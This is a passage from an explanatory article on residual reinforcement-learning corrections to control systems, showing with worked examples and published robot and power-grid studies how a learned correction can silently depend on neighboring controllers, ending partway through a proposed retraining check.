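# Learned control corrections that absorb the behavior of neighboring controllers

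## Controllers, learned corrections and neighbors

A learned control correction is a program, usually a neural network, that works alongside an existing automatic controller and adds to its output or changes how it responds. Robotics researchers use such corrections to get robot arms to handle objects that the arm's original program can't. Others have tried them on walking robots and, in simulation, on voltage control in power networks. The correction is trained on the running system or on a simulated copy of it. If other automatic controllers act on the same system during training, the training data mixes their reactions with the system's physics. A correction that works well next to those controllers may then work badly once somebody changes one of them.

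### Feedback and the closed-loop factor

A car's cruise control repeatedly measures the speed and sets the throttle according to the difference between the desired and measured speeds. Fixing the throttle at the angle calculated to give 100 km/h on a flat road would do poorly. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list the reasons: the number of passengers varies, hills and wind come and go, and no model of an engine or a tire is exact. With cruise control, the throttle affects the speed and the speed affects the throttle. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, use the word feedback for any arrangement in which two systems influence each other like this. They call the resulting cycle a closed loop, while a car with its throttle fixed at a precomputed angle runs in open loop.

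The car in this example is the plant, meaning the physical or technical system under control, without any controller. Engineers usually design the controller from a model of the plant, and the model is always somewhat inaccurate. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, calls a model estimated from data the nominal model, and uses the term nominal control for designing a controller as if that model were true. Here, a nominal controller is an existing controller designed from a model, to which someone wants to add a learned correction.

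How well a closed loop works shows in what becomes of a deviation. Suppose a gust leaves the car 8 km/h too slow. With the throttle unchanged, say, 90 percent of the gap would remain after one second, because a slower car meets less drag. Let the controller open the throttle in proportion to the gap, by enough to remove a further 40 percent of it each second. Half the gap then remains after one second, and the 8 km/h shrink to 4, 2 and 1. In symbols, with e for the deviation and t for the time step,

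e(t+1) = (a − k) · e(t),

where a = 0.9 belongs to the plant and k = 0.4 to the controller. The number in the bracket, here 0.5, is the closed-loop factor. If it lies below 1 in size, deviations die out; if it lies above 1, they grow.

Too strong a reaction makes the error grow. With k = 2 the factor becomes −1.1, so the car is 8.8 km/h too fast after one second, then 9.7 km/h too slow, and the swings keep growing. Real plants have delays and several interacting quantities, so they have several such factors, which engineers call poles. In a worked example with two poles, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control* derives a best gain that places both at one half, so the error roughly halves with each step. A much larger gain makes that system highly unstable. The single factor is enough to explain most effects of adding controllers to a loop, because anything that reacts to the speed adds its own term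 to the bracket, whoever installed it.

### Reinforcement learning and simulators

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error when nobody has a good model of the plant. The algorithm runs a candidate controller, called a policy, on a real machine or in a simulator. It gets back a record of what happened and a reward, a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a delivered package or a penalty for every km/h off target. It then changes the policy to increase the reward, and repeats. Recht describes the aim as getting a high reward from as few trials as possible.

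Reinforcement learning trials mostly run in a simulator. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning generally needs large amounts of data, which are expensive and can be unsafe to collect on real hardware. But simulators have errors too, and a policy can come to rely on them. The common remedy is domain randomization. For each trial, the simulator draws the mass, friction, motor strength or sensor delay from a range, so that only a policy that copes with the whole range scores well.

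In an experiment from *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018), a simulated robot arm had to drag an object to a target with a hook. The object came from a set of 100 that differed in shape, mass and friction, and bumps appeared at random places on the table. The policy received no information about these properties or the bumps. A hand-designed controller succeeded in 55 percent of trials, and adding a correction trained under these conditions raised success to just below 80 percent. Such training covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. Engineers vary friction because they expect it to differ from day to day, but training covers different settings of another controller only if someone includes them too.

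### Why engineers learn only a correction

In the simplest correction, the plant receives the sum of the nominal controller's action and the network's. *Residual MPC* (2025), which applies the idea to walking robots, writes it as π = π₀ + π_residual, where π₀ is the nominal controller. *Res-HIL* (2026) credits the early demonstrations to Silver and colleagues and to Johannink and colleagues, who corrected a conventional feedback controller on a real assembly task.

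One reason to learn a correction to an existing controller is that it can take less data than learning a policy from scratch. A policy learned from scratch starts by moving at random, and if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it may never earn one. With the nominal controller running underneath, some of the first trials already succeed, and the algorithm can learn from them. Silver and colleagues found that learning a correction took roughly a tenth as many training steps as learning from scratch on a pick-and-place task. In a hook task with noisy sensors, learning from scratch made no progress, while the correction raised success from about 15 to about 80 percent. On two easier pushing tasks, both approaches needed about the same number of steps to reach perfect success, though the correction did better earlier in training.

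Those results all come from simulation. Ankile and colleagues trained a correction on a real two-armed robot whose base policy imitated human demonstrations. The base policy alone picked up and placed a small woolly ball in 14 percent of attempts. After 134 practice runs, about 15 minutes of robot time, the correction raised the success rate to 64 percent. The base policy was learned, so "nominal controller" fits it only loosely, but the division of labor is the same.

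The other reason is that the system keeps the nominal controller's competence. Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the correction starts at zero and the robot initially behaves exactly as before. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, correct a voltage controller that relies on an approximate model of the power network, and limit the correction to a set fraction of the command range. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) suggests that a separate correction may lose less of the original skill than further training of the original policy would.

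The nominal controller's knowledge stays in the sum, but a wrong correction can still cancel a right command, so how much of the controller's competence survives is partly an empirical question. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), a strong base policy succeeded in 17 of 20 real-robot attempts both with and without the correction, while a weak one improved from 9 to 16. Twenty attempts are too few to reveal a small loss. Silver and colleagues started the correction at zero but still saw success drop early in training, before it recovered and overtook the alternatives. They attributed the drop to poor early estimates of how good each action was.

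### Corrections that stay fixed and corrections that adapt

A residual policy is a trained network whose output the system adds to the nominal controller's action. Engineers normally freeze its weights before installing it, so the same measurements keep producing the same correction. If the cruise control had a residual policy trained on summer tires, it would still apply the summer-tire correction after a change to winter tires.

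An adaptation module is a network that infers from recent measurements and actions how the base policy should adjust. It outputs a short vector of numbers, called the latent, which the base policy takes as an additional input. When a walking robot picks up a load, the same motor commands move its legs less, so the latent shifts within a fraction of a second and the base policy pushes harder. Rapid motor adaptation, a method from research on legged robots, is the best-known design of this type. The module's weights can stay frozen during operation, like those of a residual policy, because the adjustment happens through changes in the latent. The latent's entries are whatever numbers proved useful in training and have no labels such as "load" or "friction".

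### Neighbors

A neighbor is any other automatic controller whose actions affect the same plant. Inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, can change the voltage of the power line they share, so inverters with separate controllers are neighbors. In the study by Liu and colleagues, however, a single program controls all the inverters. Data flows that share a network link are neighbors because, as Åström and Murray describe, each is controlled by quick decisions based on local information, and the effects spread through the network only after a delay. Drones flying close together are neighbors because they affect each other through the air. In *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) give the downward push on a 34-gram quadrotor as about 9 grams when another hovers 30 cm above it.

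Neighbors can also sit above or below the corrected controller. The robot arm in *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) has a lower-level controller that tracks the commanded position and yields under contact force, and safety stops that can cut a motion short. The training simulation runs the same lower-level controller and stops as the real arm. This is good practice because the correction will have to work with them, but it also fits the correction to these particular versions.

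A learning method of this kind observes the effective plant, which is the plant together with its neighboring controllers. Silver and colleagues deliberately apply the same idea to the nominal controller, writing its response into the transition rule, the law that gives the next state for every action. An ordinary learning algorithm then treats the result as the environment. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest regarding their model-based voltage controller as internal behavior of the power network. A neighboring controller enters the transition rule in the same way, but no one has to write it in, and people may not know it is there. This claim about neighbors is an inference from how the methods are built, since the experiments of Silver and colleagues contain no neighbor that could change.

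If the inference holds, a correction can become wrong even though neither it nor the plant has changed. This can happen when somebody retunes the neighboring controller, replaces it with another make or switches it off for maintenance. Comparing the installed network with the approved one would then show identical weights, and inspecting the plant would reveal no change either. But a correction that learned to make up for a sluggish neighbor may now add to the action of a quick one, making the loop react too strongly, as the car did with k = 2.

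An error in a fixed correction can go unnoticed while the car holds its set speed, because the deviation is close to zero and the factor multiplying it has little effect. A loop whose factor has risen from 0.5 to 0.95 seems to work normally on a calm day. But if a gust slows the car by 8 km/h, the deviation after three seconds is almost 7 km/h instead of 1 km/h. A factor above 1 shows up sooner because sensor noise is enough to start the deviation growing. Errors that weaken the loop but leave it stable stay hidden longest.

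When a neighboring controller changes, an adapting correction hides the change by compensating for it. The latent moves, the base policy adjusts, and the quantity on the operator's screen returns to its target. The evidence of the change is in the latent, which no operator will see unless someone has arranged to record it. Similarly, a car with cruise control holds its set speed on a long hill, and only the throttle position shows that the car is climbing. Åström and Murray count a system's insensitivity to variations in its own parts among the benefits of feedback, but this insensitivity also makes it harder to find out whether a part has changed. Compensation also reduces the room left for further adjustment. A throttle that is already almost fully open can't open much more for a steeper stretch of road, and a base policy that has shifted a long way to make up for one neighbor may have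 little room to respond to the next disturbance.

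## How a learned correction comes to depend on a neighbor

### The averaged transition law

A formula for the effective plant shows where the neighbor's control rule enters the training data.

Let P(s′ | s, a, v) be the plant's transition law, the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the correction outputs a and the neighbor applies v. The nominal controller's response counts as part of P here, as in the work of Silver and colleagues. The neighbor has its own rule π_N, where π_N(v | s) is the probability of action v in state s. The training record contains s, a and s′, but has no column for v. Over many visits to the same state with the same a, the next states therefore occur with the frequencies

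P_eff(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π_N(v | s) · P(s′ | s, a, v),

where the sum runs over everything the neighbor might do. Suppose that in a certain state a neighboring controller opens a valve on eight visits out of ten and leaves it shut on the other two. The record then contains the open-valve outcome 80 percent of the time and the shut-valve outcome 20 percent, just as if the plant itself behaved randomly. If the neighbor always does the same thing in the same state, the sum has only one term, and the record looks like that of a slightly different plant.

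*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a more general version of this sum for one agent among several. The agent can treat the others as part of its environment, as ordinary residual training does, or try to estimate their policies and the true dynamics separately.

The problem doesn't show up in training, because P_eff is a perfectly good law as long as the neighbor keeps its rule. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that each learner faces a stationary single-agent problem when all other agents keep their policies fixed. But *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) writes the learner's optimal policy as a best response, a function of the other agents' policies, so it generally changes when they do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's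 expected return can shift while both the agent and the environment stay the same. The other agents in that literature change because they are learning, whereas a neighboring controller in a plant would usually change because a technician loaded a new parameter file, perhaps years after the correction finished training.

The formula assumes that the neighbor's action depends only on the current state. A controller that sums up past deviations, as many industrial controllers do, reacts to a history that s does not contain. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that one agent's view of a shared system is in general non-Markovian, meaning the latest observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation. A residual policy that receives only the current state then fits an average over the histories that came up in training. A neighbor below the correction, such as a motor controller that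 tracks its commands, also reacts to a, so its rule becomes π_N(v | s, a), but the sum keeps its form.

### A worked example

Take a plant with a single deviation x and the law

x′ = 1.2x + u + v,

where x′ is the deviation one step later, u the total command from the nominal controller and any correction, and v the neighbor's command. With no controller at all, a deviation grows by 20 percent per step.

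An engineer designs the nominal controller from a model that contains the plant but not the neighbor. She wants deviations to halve at each step and chooses u = −0.7x, which gives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The neighbor, meanwhile, applies v = −0.6x. With both running,

x′ = 1.2x − 0.7x − 0.6x = −0.1x.

A deviation of 10 becomes −1 and then 0.1, so the loop settles faster than the engineer intended. She might leave it alone if she cares only about x, but she may want the designed response back, for instance because the nominal controller is driving the actuator hard for little benefit. She therefore adds a correction c·x and trains it with a penalty on (x′ − 0.5x)², the squared distance from the designed response. The loop becomes x′ = (−0.1 + c)x, and the penalty is smallest at c = 0.6. The correction cancels the neighbor's −0.6x, which the design left out. The total command is now u = −0.7x + 0.6x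 = −0.1x, so most of the control action comes from the neighbor.

A more conventional objective leads to the same correction. Suppose training minimizes x² plus 7.14 times u², a standard trade-off between deviation and effort. On the effective plant x′ = 0.6x + u, the optimal total command is again −0.1x, which means a correction of +0.6x. On the plant without the neighbor, the same objective would have led to a total command of about −0.52x. The objective penalizes u but not v, so it rewards leaving work to the neighbor. With random disturbances of variance 1 at every step, performance looks much better with the correction, as the average objective falls from about 4.5 for the nominal controller alone to about 1.4. An objective that penalizes x² alone gives a much smaller correction, +0.1x, which keeps the loop stable, with a factor of 0.6, if the neighbor stops. How heavily a correction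 relies on its neighbor therefore depends on the objective.

Suppose someone then retunes the neighbor to a gain of 0.2 or switches it off. The nominal factor is 1.2 − 0.7 − g, where g is the neighbor's gain, and the correction adds 0.6. The variances assume unit-variance noise at each step.

| Neighbor's gain | Factor, nominal alone | Factor, nominal plus correction | Variance of x, nominal alone | Variance of x, nominal plus correction |
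|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 (retuned) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| 0 (switched off) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.33 | grows without limit |

The engineer's model of the system is completely right only when the neighbor is off. In that case, the nominal controller alone has the factor 0.5, as she chose. With the correction added, the factor is 1.1, so a deviation doubles in about 7 steps (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). The correction still acts to cancel the neighbor's effect, which is now absent, and this removes most of the braking that the nominal controller supplies. Bounding the correction's output would stop the growth at some level, because the nominal reaction keeps increasing with x while the bounded correction does not.

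With a gain of 0.2 the loop stays stable but becomes sluggish. If x′ = f·x + w, where w is noise with variance 1, the variance V of x settles where V = f²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − f²). V is 1.33 for f = 0.5 and 5.26 for f = 0.9, so the standard deviation roughly doubles, from 1.15 to 2.29. The nominal controller alone would have held the variance at 1.10.

The trained correction makes the loop more tolerant of high neighbor gains but less tolerant of low ones. The nominal loop is stable for neighbor gains between −0.5 and 1.5, and the corrected loop for gains between 0.1 and 2.1. The new range excludes zero. People routinely switch controllers off, and the corrected loop becomes unstable when they do this to the neighbor.

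Longer training does not help either, because the closer the correction comes to its optimum, the more exactly it cancels the neighbor. If the engineer had stopped halfway, at a correction of +0.3x, the loop without the neighbor would have a factor of 0.8, which is slow but safe. Turning the neighbor off occasionally during training is not enough. If it had been off in a random tenth of the training steps, the squared penalty would have led to a correction of +0.54x, and the factor without the neighbor would be 1.04, still above 1. This is because the algorithm minimizes an average over all steps, and the neighbor is on in nine tenths of them.

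### Why the data cannot separate plant from neighbor

The training record cannot show that 1.2 belongs to the plant and −0.6 to the neighboring controller, because it depends on the plant factor and the neighbor's gain only through their difference, 1.2 − 0.6. In three noise-free entries from the example, x = 10 with u = −7 gives a next deviation of −1, x = 10 with u = −1 gives 5, and x = −4 with u = 2 gives −0.4. Subtracting u from each result leaves 6, 6 and −2.4, which is 0.6 times x every time. Noise makes the estimate of 0.6 less precise and more data improve it, but more data can't separate the two parts, since every pair with that difference fits equally well.

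| Plant factor | Neighbor's gain | x′ − u during training | Factor of the corrected loop, neighbor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6x | 1.4 |
| 1.2 (true) | 0.6 (true) | 0.6x | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6x | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6x | 0.5 |

The last column shows what an approver would want to know, and its entries range from violently unstable to exactly as designed. The bottom row describes a plant with no neighbor, which is what an ordinary learning algorithm in effect assumes, since its model doesn't include one.

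Control engineers have known about a closely related problem for half a century. System identification, the estimation of a plant model from recorded inputs and outputs, becomes difficult when a controller is running during the recording. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) says that operating data from production plants and from transport, heating and water systems usually come from a loop with an active controller. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) point out in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that safety or production needs often prevent engineers from removing the controllers, even for an experiment.

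Gustavsson and colleagues consider a plant with one state and two unknown parameters, a for its own dynamics and b for the strength of its input. The input comes from a proportional regulator, u = g·y, where y is the measured output. They show that the estimates a + γg and b + γ fit the data equally well for every value of γ. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, derives the same family of estimates with the sign of the feedback reversed and concludes that no unique solution exists.

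The regulator's output is recorded in that example, so the same result implies that logging the neighbor's command v may not be enough to identify the plant. Suppose v acts on the plant with an unknown strength b, so that x′ = a·x + b·v + u. Since v is always −0.6x, a = 1.2 with b = 1 gives the same record as a = 0.9 with b = 0.5. As Gustavsson and colleagues stress, knowing the regulator's gain does not help. Prior knowledge of a or b does help, because an engineer who logs v and is certain that b = 1, for example, can subtract v and find that a = 1.2.

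Some experiments can also remove the ambiguity. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that for linear systems it is enough to add an independent signal to the input or to switch between sufficiently different regulators. Two regulators suffice if the system has as many inputs as outputs. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström show in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that such switching can always make a plant as identifiable as it would be without feedback, and that the required number of regulators depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. In the example, suppose the neighbor runs for a while with gain 0.6 and then with gain 0.2, and v is recorded. The data then give two equations, a − 0.6b = 0.6 and a − 0.2b = 1.0, whose solution is a = 1.2 and b = 1.

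Without a record of v, the same experiment doesn't determine the plant factor. The learner finds 0.6 in one period and 1.0 in the other, which shows that something changed by 0.4, but a plant factor of 1.5 with gains of 0.9 and 0.5 fits just as well. Only a period with the neighbor fully off gives the plant factor directly.

Exploration by the learner is no substitute for disturbing the neighbor's command v. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) recounts a 1979 result by Borkar and Varaiya about a learner that repeatedly fits the likeliest model and then acts optimally for it. Such a learner can settle on a wrong model and a policy that together predict exactly what happens. In the worked example, the learner ends with the model x′ = 0.6x + u and the policy u = −0.1x, which together predict 0.5x, and this matches the sensor readings. *Optimistic World Models* uses the result to argue for exploration,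 which means trying actions that look inferior. With a neighbor, however, varying u only measures the response to u more accurately, because v stays tied to x whatever the learner tries.

Sometimes the form of the neighbor's rule lets an engineer separate its effect from the plant's. Suppose the neighbor reacts one step late, so that the record contains a term in the previous deviation. An engineer who knows that the plant has no such memory can assign the term to the neighbor and recover 1.2. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a plant with one input and one output under constant, linear, noise-free feedback with no outside signal. A later survey by Gustavsson and colleagues explains that checking such a condition requires the true order of the plant,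 meaning roughly how many past values its law involves. The engineer must know the order beforehand and cannot establish it from the data, because a plant with a longer law can produce the same record.

Closed-loop data can be enough to identify some process parameters but not others. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example with two parameters, A and τ. Open-loop data determine both uniquely, but under feedback only τ remains identifiable. What can be identified under feedback depends on prior knowledge of the system and its controller, and on which inputs the experimenter can excite.

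In a network of many connected parts, unmeasured neighbors can affect a fitted model in more ways. Weerts, Linder and colleagues (2019), in *Abstractions of linear dynamic networks for input selection in local module identification*, remove unmeasured signals from a linear network while keeping the behavior of the remaining signals the same. This generally changes the links between the remaining signals, so a model fitted to the measured signals can predict them perfectly and still contain links that match no physical part. Weerts and colleagues also work out which signals an engineer must measure to keep one particular link unchanged, which is useful when deciding what to log around a correction. *Local module identification in dynamic networks* (2018) shows that inputs left out of the model end up in its noise term. For example, if the neighbor reacts to errors in its own sensor, those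 reactions make the plant look noisier.

These results concern linear models that engineers fit deliberately, whereas a residual policy may never contain an explicit model of the plant. Applying them to learned corrections is therefore an inference, though a short one. If two plants produce the same record for every action the learner might try, and the reward depends only on recorded quantities, they also produce the same rewards. No algorithm can then use that record to prefer the correction suited to one of them, even with a richer network or longer training. Prior assumptions can favor one correction, but that preference then comes from the assumptions rather than the record. The same ambiguity affects the latents of adaptation modules. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) note in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* that a heavy drone can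 move just like a lighter one with weaker motors.

### When a change stays hidden

A change may not show while the deviation stays near zero, because the correction and the neighbor both output almost nothing there. Even a deviation that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step takes 73 steps to go from 0.001 to 1 if nothing else disturbs the loop.

Even with noise moving the loop, the milder change is easy to overlook. With the neighbor at 0.2, the average of x stays at zero, so a display of averages shows nothing new. A single reading helps little, because a deviation of 2.3 is typical after the change, but deviations at least that large also occurred in about one step in twenty before it. The change shows up in the spread of many readings and in how slowly each deviation fades, and a monitor needs many steps to measure either.

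Dependence on a neighbor that acts only in rare states can stay hidden far longer. Suppose the neighbor is a protective controller that applies −0.6x only when the deviation exceeds 5 in size, and that training included large starting deviations, so the correction learned to cope with them. The correction then learns to add +0.6x beyond 5 and nothing below it. After someone disables the protection, the factor for ordinary deviations is still 0.5, as designed. With unit noise, the deviation exceeds 5 in about one step in 67,000. Whenever that happens, the factor is 1.1 and the deviation tends to keep growing. Until then, operating data can't distinguish the loop from a healthy one, because the two behave identically at smaller deviations.

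Without a record of v, a change is hard to explain even after somebody notices it. After the neighbor's gain is retuned to 0.2, x′ − u equals 1.0x instead of 0.6x. The same figures would appear if the gain had stayed at 0.6 and the plant factor had risen from 1.2 to 1.6, so a maintenance crew could reasonably start by looking for a worn part. A log of v would show the ratio of v to x changing from −0.6 to −0.2 at the first step with a measurable deviation, which identifies the neighbor as the source of the change.

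A change in the neighbor shows quickly when the plant moves a lot, as the car did after the gust, or when the neighbor carries a steady load. Suppose a constant load of −1 acts on the plant and the neighbor offsets it, so that v = −0.6x + 1. If the neighbor stops, nothing offsets the load, and the deviation grows even without noise, to −1 after one step, −2.1 after two and −3.3 after three.

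## Checking a residual policy for dependence on neighbors

An operating log may not separate a neighboring controller's effects from the plant's, but whoever trained the correction can often retrain it with the neighbor changed. Residual policies are well suited to this comparison because their weights stay fixed after training and their output has the same units as the nominal controller's command. An engineer can give the same state to two residual policies trained under different conditions and subtract one output from the other. The meaning of the difference depends on how training produces those outputs.

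### How a residual policy learns

Silver and colleagues write the combined action in state s as

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s),

where π is the nominal controller, f is the network and θ stands for its weights. At each training step, the algorithm takes the network's output, adds random noise so that it tries new actions, adds the nominal command and sends the sum to the plant. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, developed the same method independently at about the same time. Their algorithm stores the state, the network's own action with its noise, and the next state. The record omits the nominal command, which shows only in its effect on the next state. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the network learns under the law

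T^(π)(s, a, s′) = T(s, π(s) + a, s′),

where T is the plant's own transition law.

Both groups train f alongside a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. Training shifts f's output toward actions that the critic rates higher. The size and direction of each shift come from a gradient, which measures how small changes in θ affect the rating. The nominal controller doesn't contain θ, so the gradient of the sum equals the gradient of f alone, and the nominal controller can be a planning program or a set of hand-written rules with no usable derivative. The update has no term for a neighbor either, but a neighbor affects the weights through the critic, which learns from data that the neighbor helped to produce.

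The correction's last layer starts at zero, but a critic with random weights would soon push the output in an arbitrary direction. Silver and colleagues therefore train the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold reduced the early drop in success, though training took about as long overall. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) hold the correction at zero for a fixed 100,000 steps. During this phase, the critic learns the expected reward with no correction, and a helpful neighbor raises that estimate.

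### The experiments of 2018

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, with five training runs per task. The nominal controllers had different faults. One pushed a block as if friction were more than five times its actual value and succeeded in about 45 percent of trials. Another planned in coarse steps and succeeded in about half. The learned correction raised both success rates to essentially 100 percent. In another task, the nominal controller was a lookup table of 500 actions computed from a learned model, and the corrected version outperformed even the slower controller that produced the table's actions.

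The pick-and-place task is the most relevant to neighbors. Silver and colleagues deliberately set the nominal controller's gains too high, which made the arm overshoot and oscillate, and the success rate fell to about half. The correction learned to compensate and reached 100 percent success after roughly a million simulator steps. If somebody later restored the proper gains, the correction would be compensating for a fault that no longer existed. Silver and colleagues did not test this, so we don't know how much the success rate would fall.

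Johannink and colleagues trained a correction to a hand-designed controller on a real arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them. With the standing blocks in their expected positions, both the hand-designed controller and the corrected one succeeded in all 20 trials. With the blocks randomly tilted by up to 20 degrees, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected one in 15. Training took about 8,000 steps, or three hours.

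Johannink and colleagues also added a constant error to the commands, as a badly calibrated controller might. In simulation, with ten training runs per setting, the hand-designed controller got steadily worse as the error grew, while the corrected system's reward stayed level because, they explain, the learner can counteract the error. Training on the real arm also succeeded with the error. A correction that has learned to output −0.1 against an error of +0.1 will push the arm off by the same amount in the other direction once a technician recalibrates it. This follows from adding the two numbers, but Johannink and colleagues report no trial in which they removed the error after training.

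Both groups also trained with neighbors below the corrected controller. Johannink and colleagues moved the simulated arm through a position controller and the real arm through an impedance controller, which yields on contact. In most of Silver and colleagues' tasks, actions are changes in the gripper's position, which something in the simulator must turn into arm movement.

### Another controller inside the transition law

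Schaff and Walter give a more explicit version of the transition law, in which a person takes the place of the nominal controller. Their correction assists a human pilot and sees the pilot's current command a₀ as well as the state s. It learns under the law

T′([s, a₀], a_r, [s′, a₀′]) = T(s, a₀ + a_r, s′) · P(a₀′ | π₀(s′)),

where a_r is the correction's action and π₀ is the pilot's way of flying. The factor T covers the physics. The factor P gives the probability that the pilot issues the command a₀′ in the new state. Seeing the current command does not remove the dependence on the pilot, because the reward also depends on what the pilot does next.

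They trained corrections for a simulated spacecraft landing with three artificial pilots. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action 80 percent of the time, and the noisy pilot acts at random half the time. The imitation pilot is a set of networks that copy nine novice human players, and it occasionally switches between them at random. Schaff and Walter then tested every correction with every pilot for 1,000 landings per pair, and the table gives the crash rates.

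| Correction trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.567 | 0.794 | 0.996 |
| Laggy pilot | 0.397 | 0.495 | 0.988 |
| Noisy pilot | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.481 |
| Imitation pilot | 0.293 | 0.161 | 0.015 |

In the last column, the correction trained with the imitation pilot almost eliminates crashes, while the one trained with the laggy pilot barely helps. The physics and reward were the same, so apart from chance, the difference comes from the pilot used in training. But training with the matching pilot isn't always best. The laggy pilot crashed far less with the correction trained on the noisy pilot than with its own, perhaps because, as Schaff and Walter suspect, the noisy pilot produced more varied training data.

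Two corrections can also have similar success rates while doing very different things, which is a reason to compare their outputs directly. The imitation pilot landed at the right place in only 0.3 percent of attempts, both with its own correction and without any. That correction had learned to avoid crashes but had learned nothing about the landing site.

A thousand landings measure one trained network's crash rate to within a few percentage points, but they don't show how much the rate would change if the correction were trained again with the same pilot. If each correction came from a single run, as the description suggests, variation between runs may explain some of the smaller gaps in the table. It is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.015 and 0.988, particularly since a quadrotor task showed a similar pattern. In that task, the imitation pilot crashed in 0.1 percent of flights with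 its own correction and in 18 and 76 percent with the other two corrections.

### Current uses

Researchers now often put residual policies on top of large pretrained robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Because these base policies are expensive to retrain, researchers usually freeze them and train only a small correction. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* trains the correction entirely in simulation, on top of a simulated version of the base policy, then uses it with a different base policy on the real robot. The correction receives the base policy's command as an input, and the two base policies should give similar commands because they learned from the same human demonstrations.

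The system thus deliberately changes the controller underneath the correction, after carefully matching the old and new controllers. Across five tasks with 20 real-world attempts each, the correction raised the success rate from 42 to 76 percent, compared with 38 to 86 percent in simulation. The smaller real-world gain could come from remaining differences between the base policies, or from contact friction and gripper compliance, which *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* names as possible causes of poor corrections. The success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

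*VLaRL* (2026), which also trains a correction in simulation on a frozen robot policy, describes a method that uses residual learning to generate data for retraining the base policy. The object-centric study retrains its base policy on the corrected robot's successful runs. If the correction had absorbed a neighbor's behavior, the retrained base policy could absorb it too, and removing the correction would no longer remove the dependence. This is an inference, but it's a reason to check the correction before using its runs as training data.

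Power engineers use the method for volt-var control, in which inverters hold grid voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 33, 69 and 118 connection points. Their nominal controller calculates commands from a network model whose line resistances and reactances are 30 or 50 percent too high. The correction reduced the shortfall from the best possible result by 44 to 75 percent compared with reinforcement learning from scratch. Training a second correction on top of the first reduced it by about 80 percent. In this stacked version, the system the upper correction controls includes the lower one, so retraining the lower one later would change the upper one's environment.

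*Partially Observable Residual Reinforcement Learning for PV-Inverter-Based Voltage Control in Distribution Grids* (Bouchkati, Sabirov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network model with a droop rule. Each solar inverter adjusts its reactive power as its local voltage rises, and cuts its active power if the voltage still exceeds the upper limit. The correction uses only measurements taken at the inverters it controls, so other devices on the grid affect its inputs only through the voltages and power flows at those inverters. This makes it more practical than the approach of Liu and colleagues, which needs measurements from the whole network. Here too, one program commands all the controlled inverters.

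Learned corrections are also used on other power equipment. In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional controller moves the gates of a pumped-storage plant to meet its power commitment while a learned correction adjusts the speed to limit wear. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) adds a learned correction to a rule-based controller for energy storage that smooths a data center's power demand. This correction learns from a prediction model rather than by trial and error, but its last layer also starts at zero. Both papers keep the correction within fixed limits.

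The table lists the controllers that acted alongside the main corrections during training.

| Study | Other controllers active in training | Varied in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | One nominal controller per task | No, although object and table properties varied in one task |
| Johannink and colleagues | Hand-designed controller, with a position or impedance controller below it | Not within a run; separate runs had different command errors |
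| Schaff and Walter | Artificial pilot | Yes for the imitation pilot, which switched between copies of several people |
| Object-centric study | Frozen simulated base policy | No; a matched real version replaced it afterward |
| Liu and colleagues | Model-based optimizer, plus an earlier correction in the stacked version | No |
| Bouchkati and colleagues | Droop rule | No; the rule was fixed |

Only Schaff and Walter come close to treating another controller as something that might change. In their initial tests, training one correction with all three kinds of pilot brought little improvement. It helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but the imitation pilot crashed considerably more often.

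### Subtracting two residuals

This check is a proposal derived from the training method. Schaff and Walter's experiment with crossed pilots is the closest precedent among these studies, but it compares success and crash rates rather than the corrections' outputs.

1. List every controller that acted on the plant while the training data accumulated, with its version and settings. Include lower-level motor controllers, safety stops, command limits, earlier learned corrections and people who intervened.
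2. Train the residual policy five times with all of them at their normal settings. Change only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the exploration noise.
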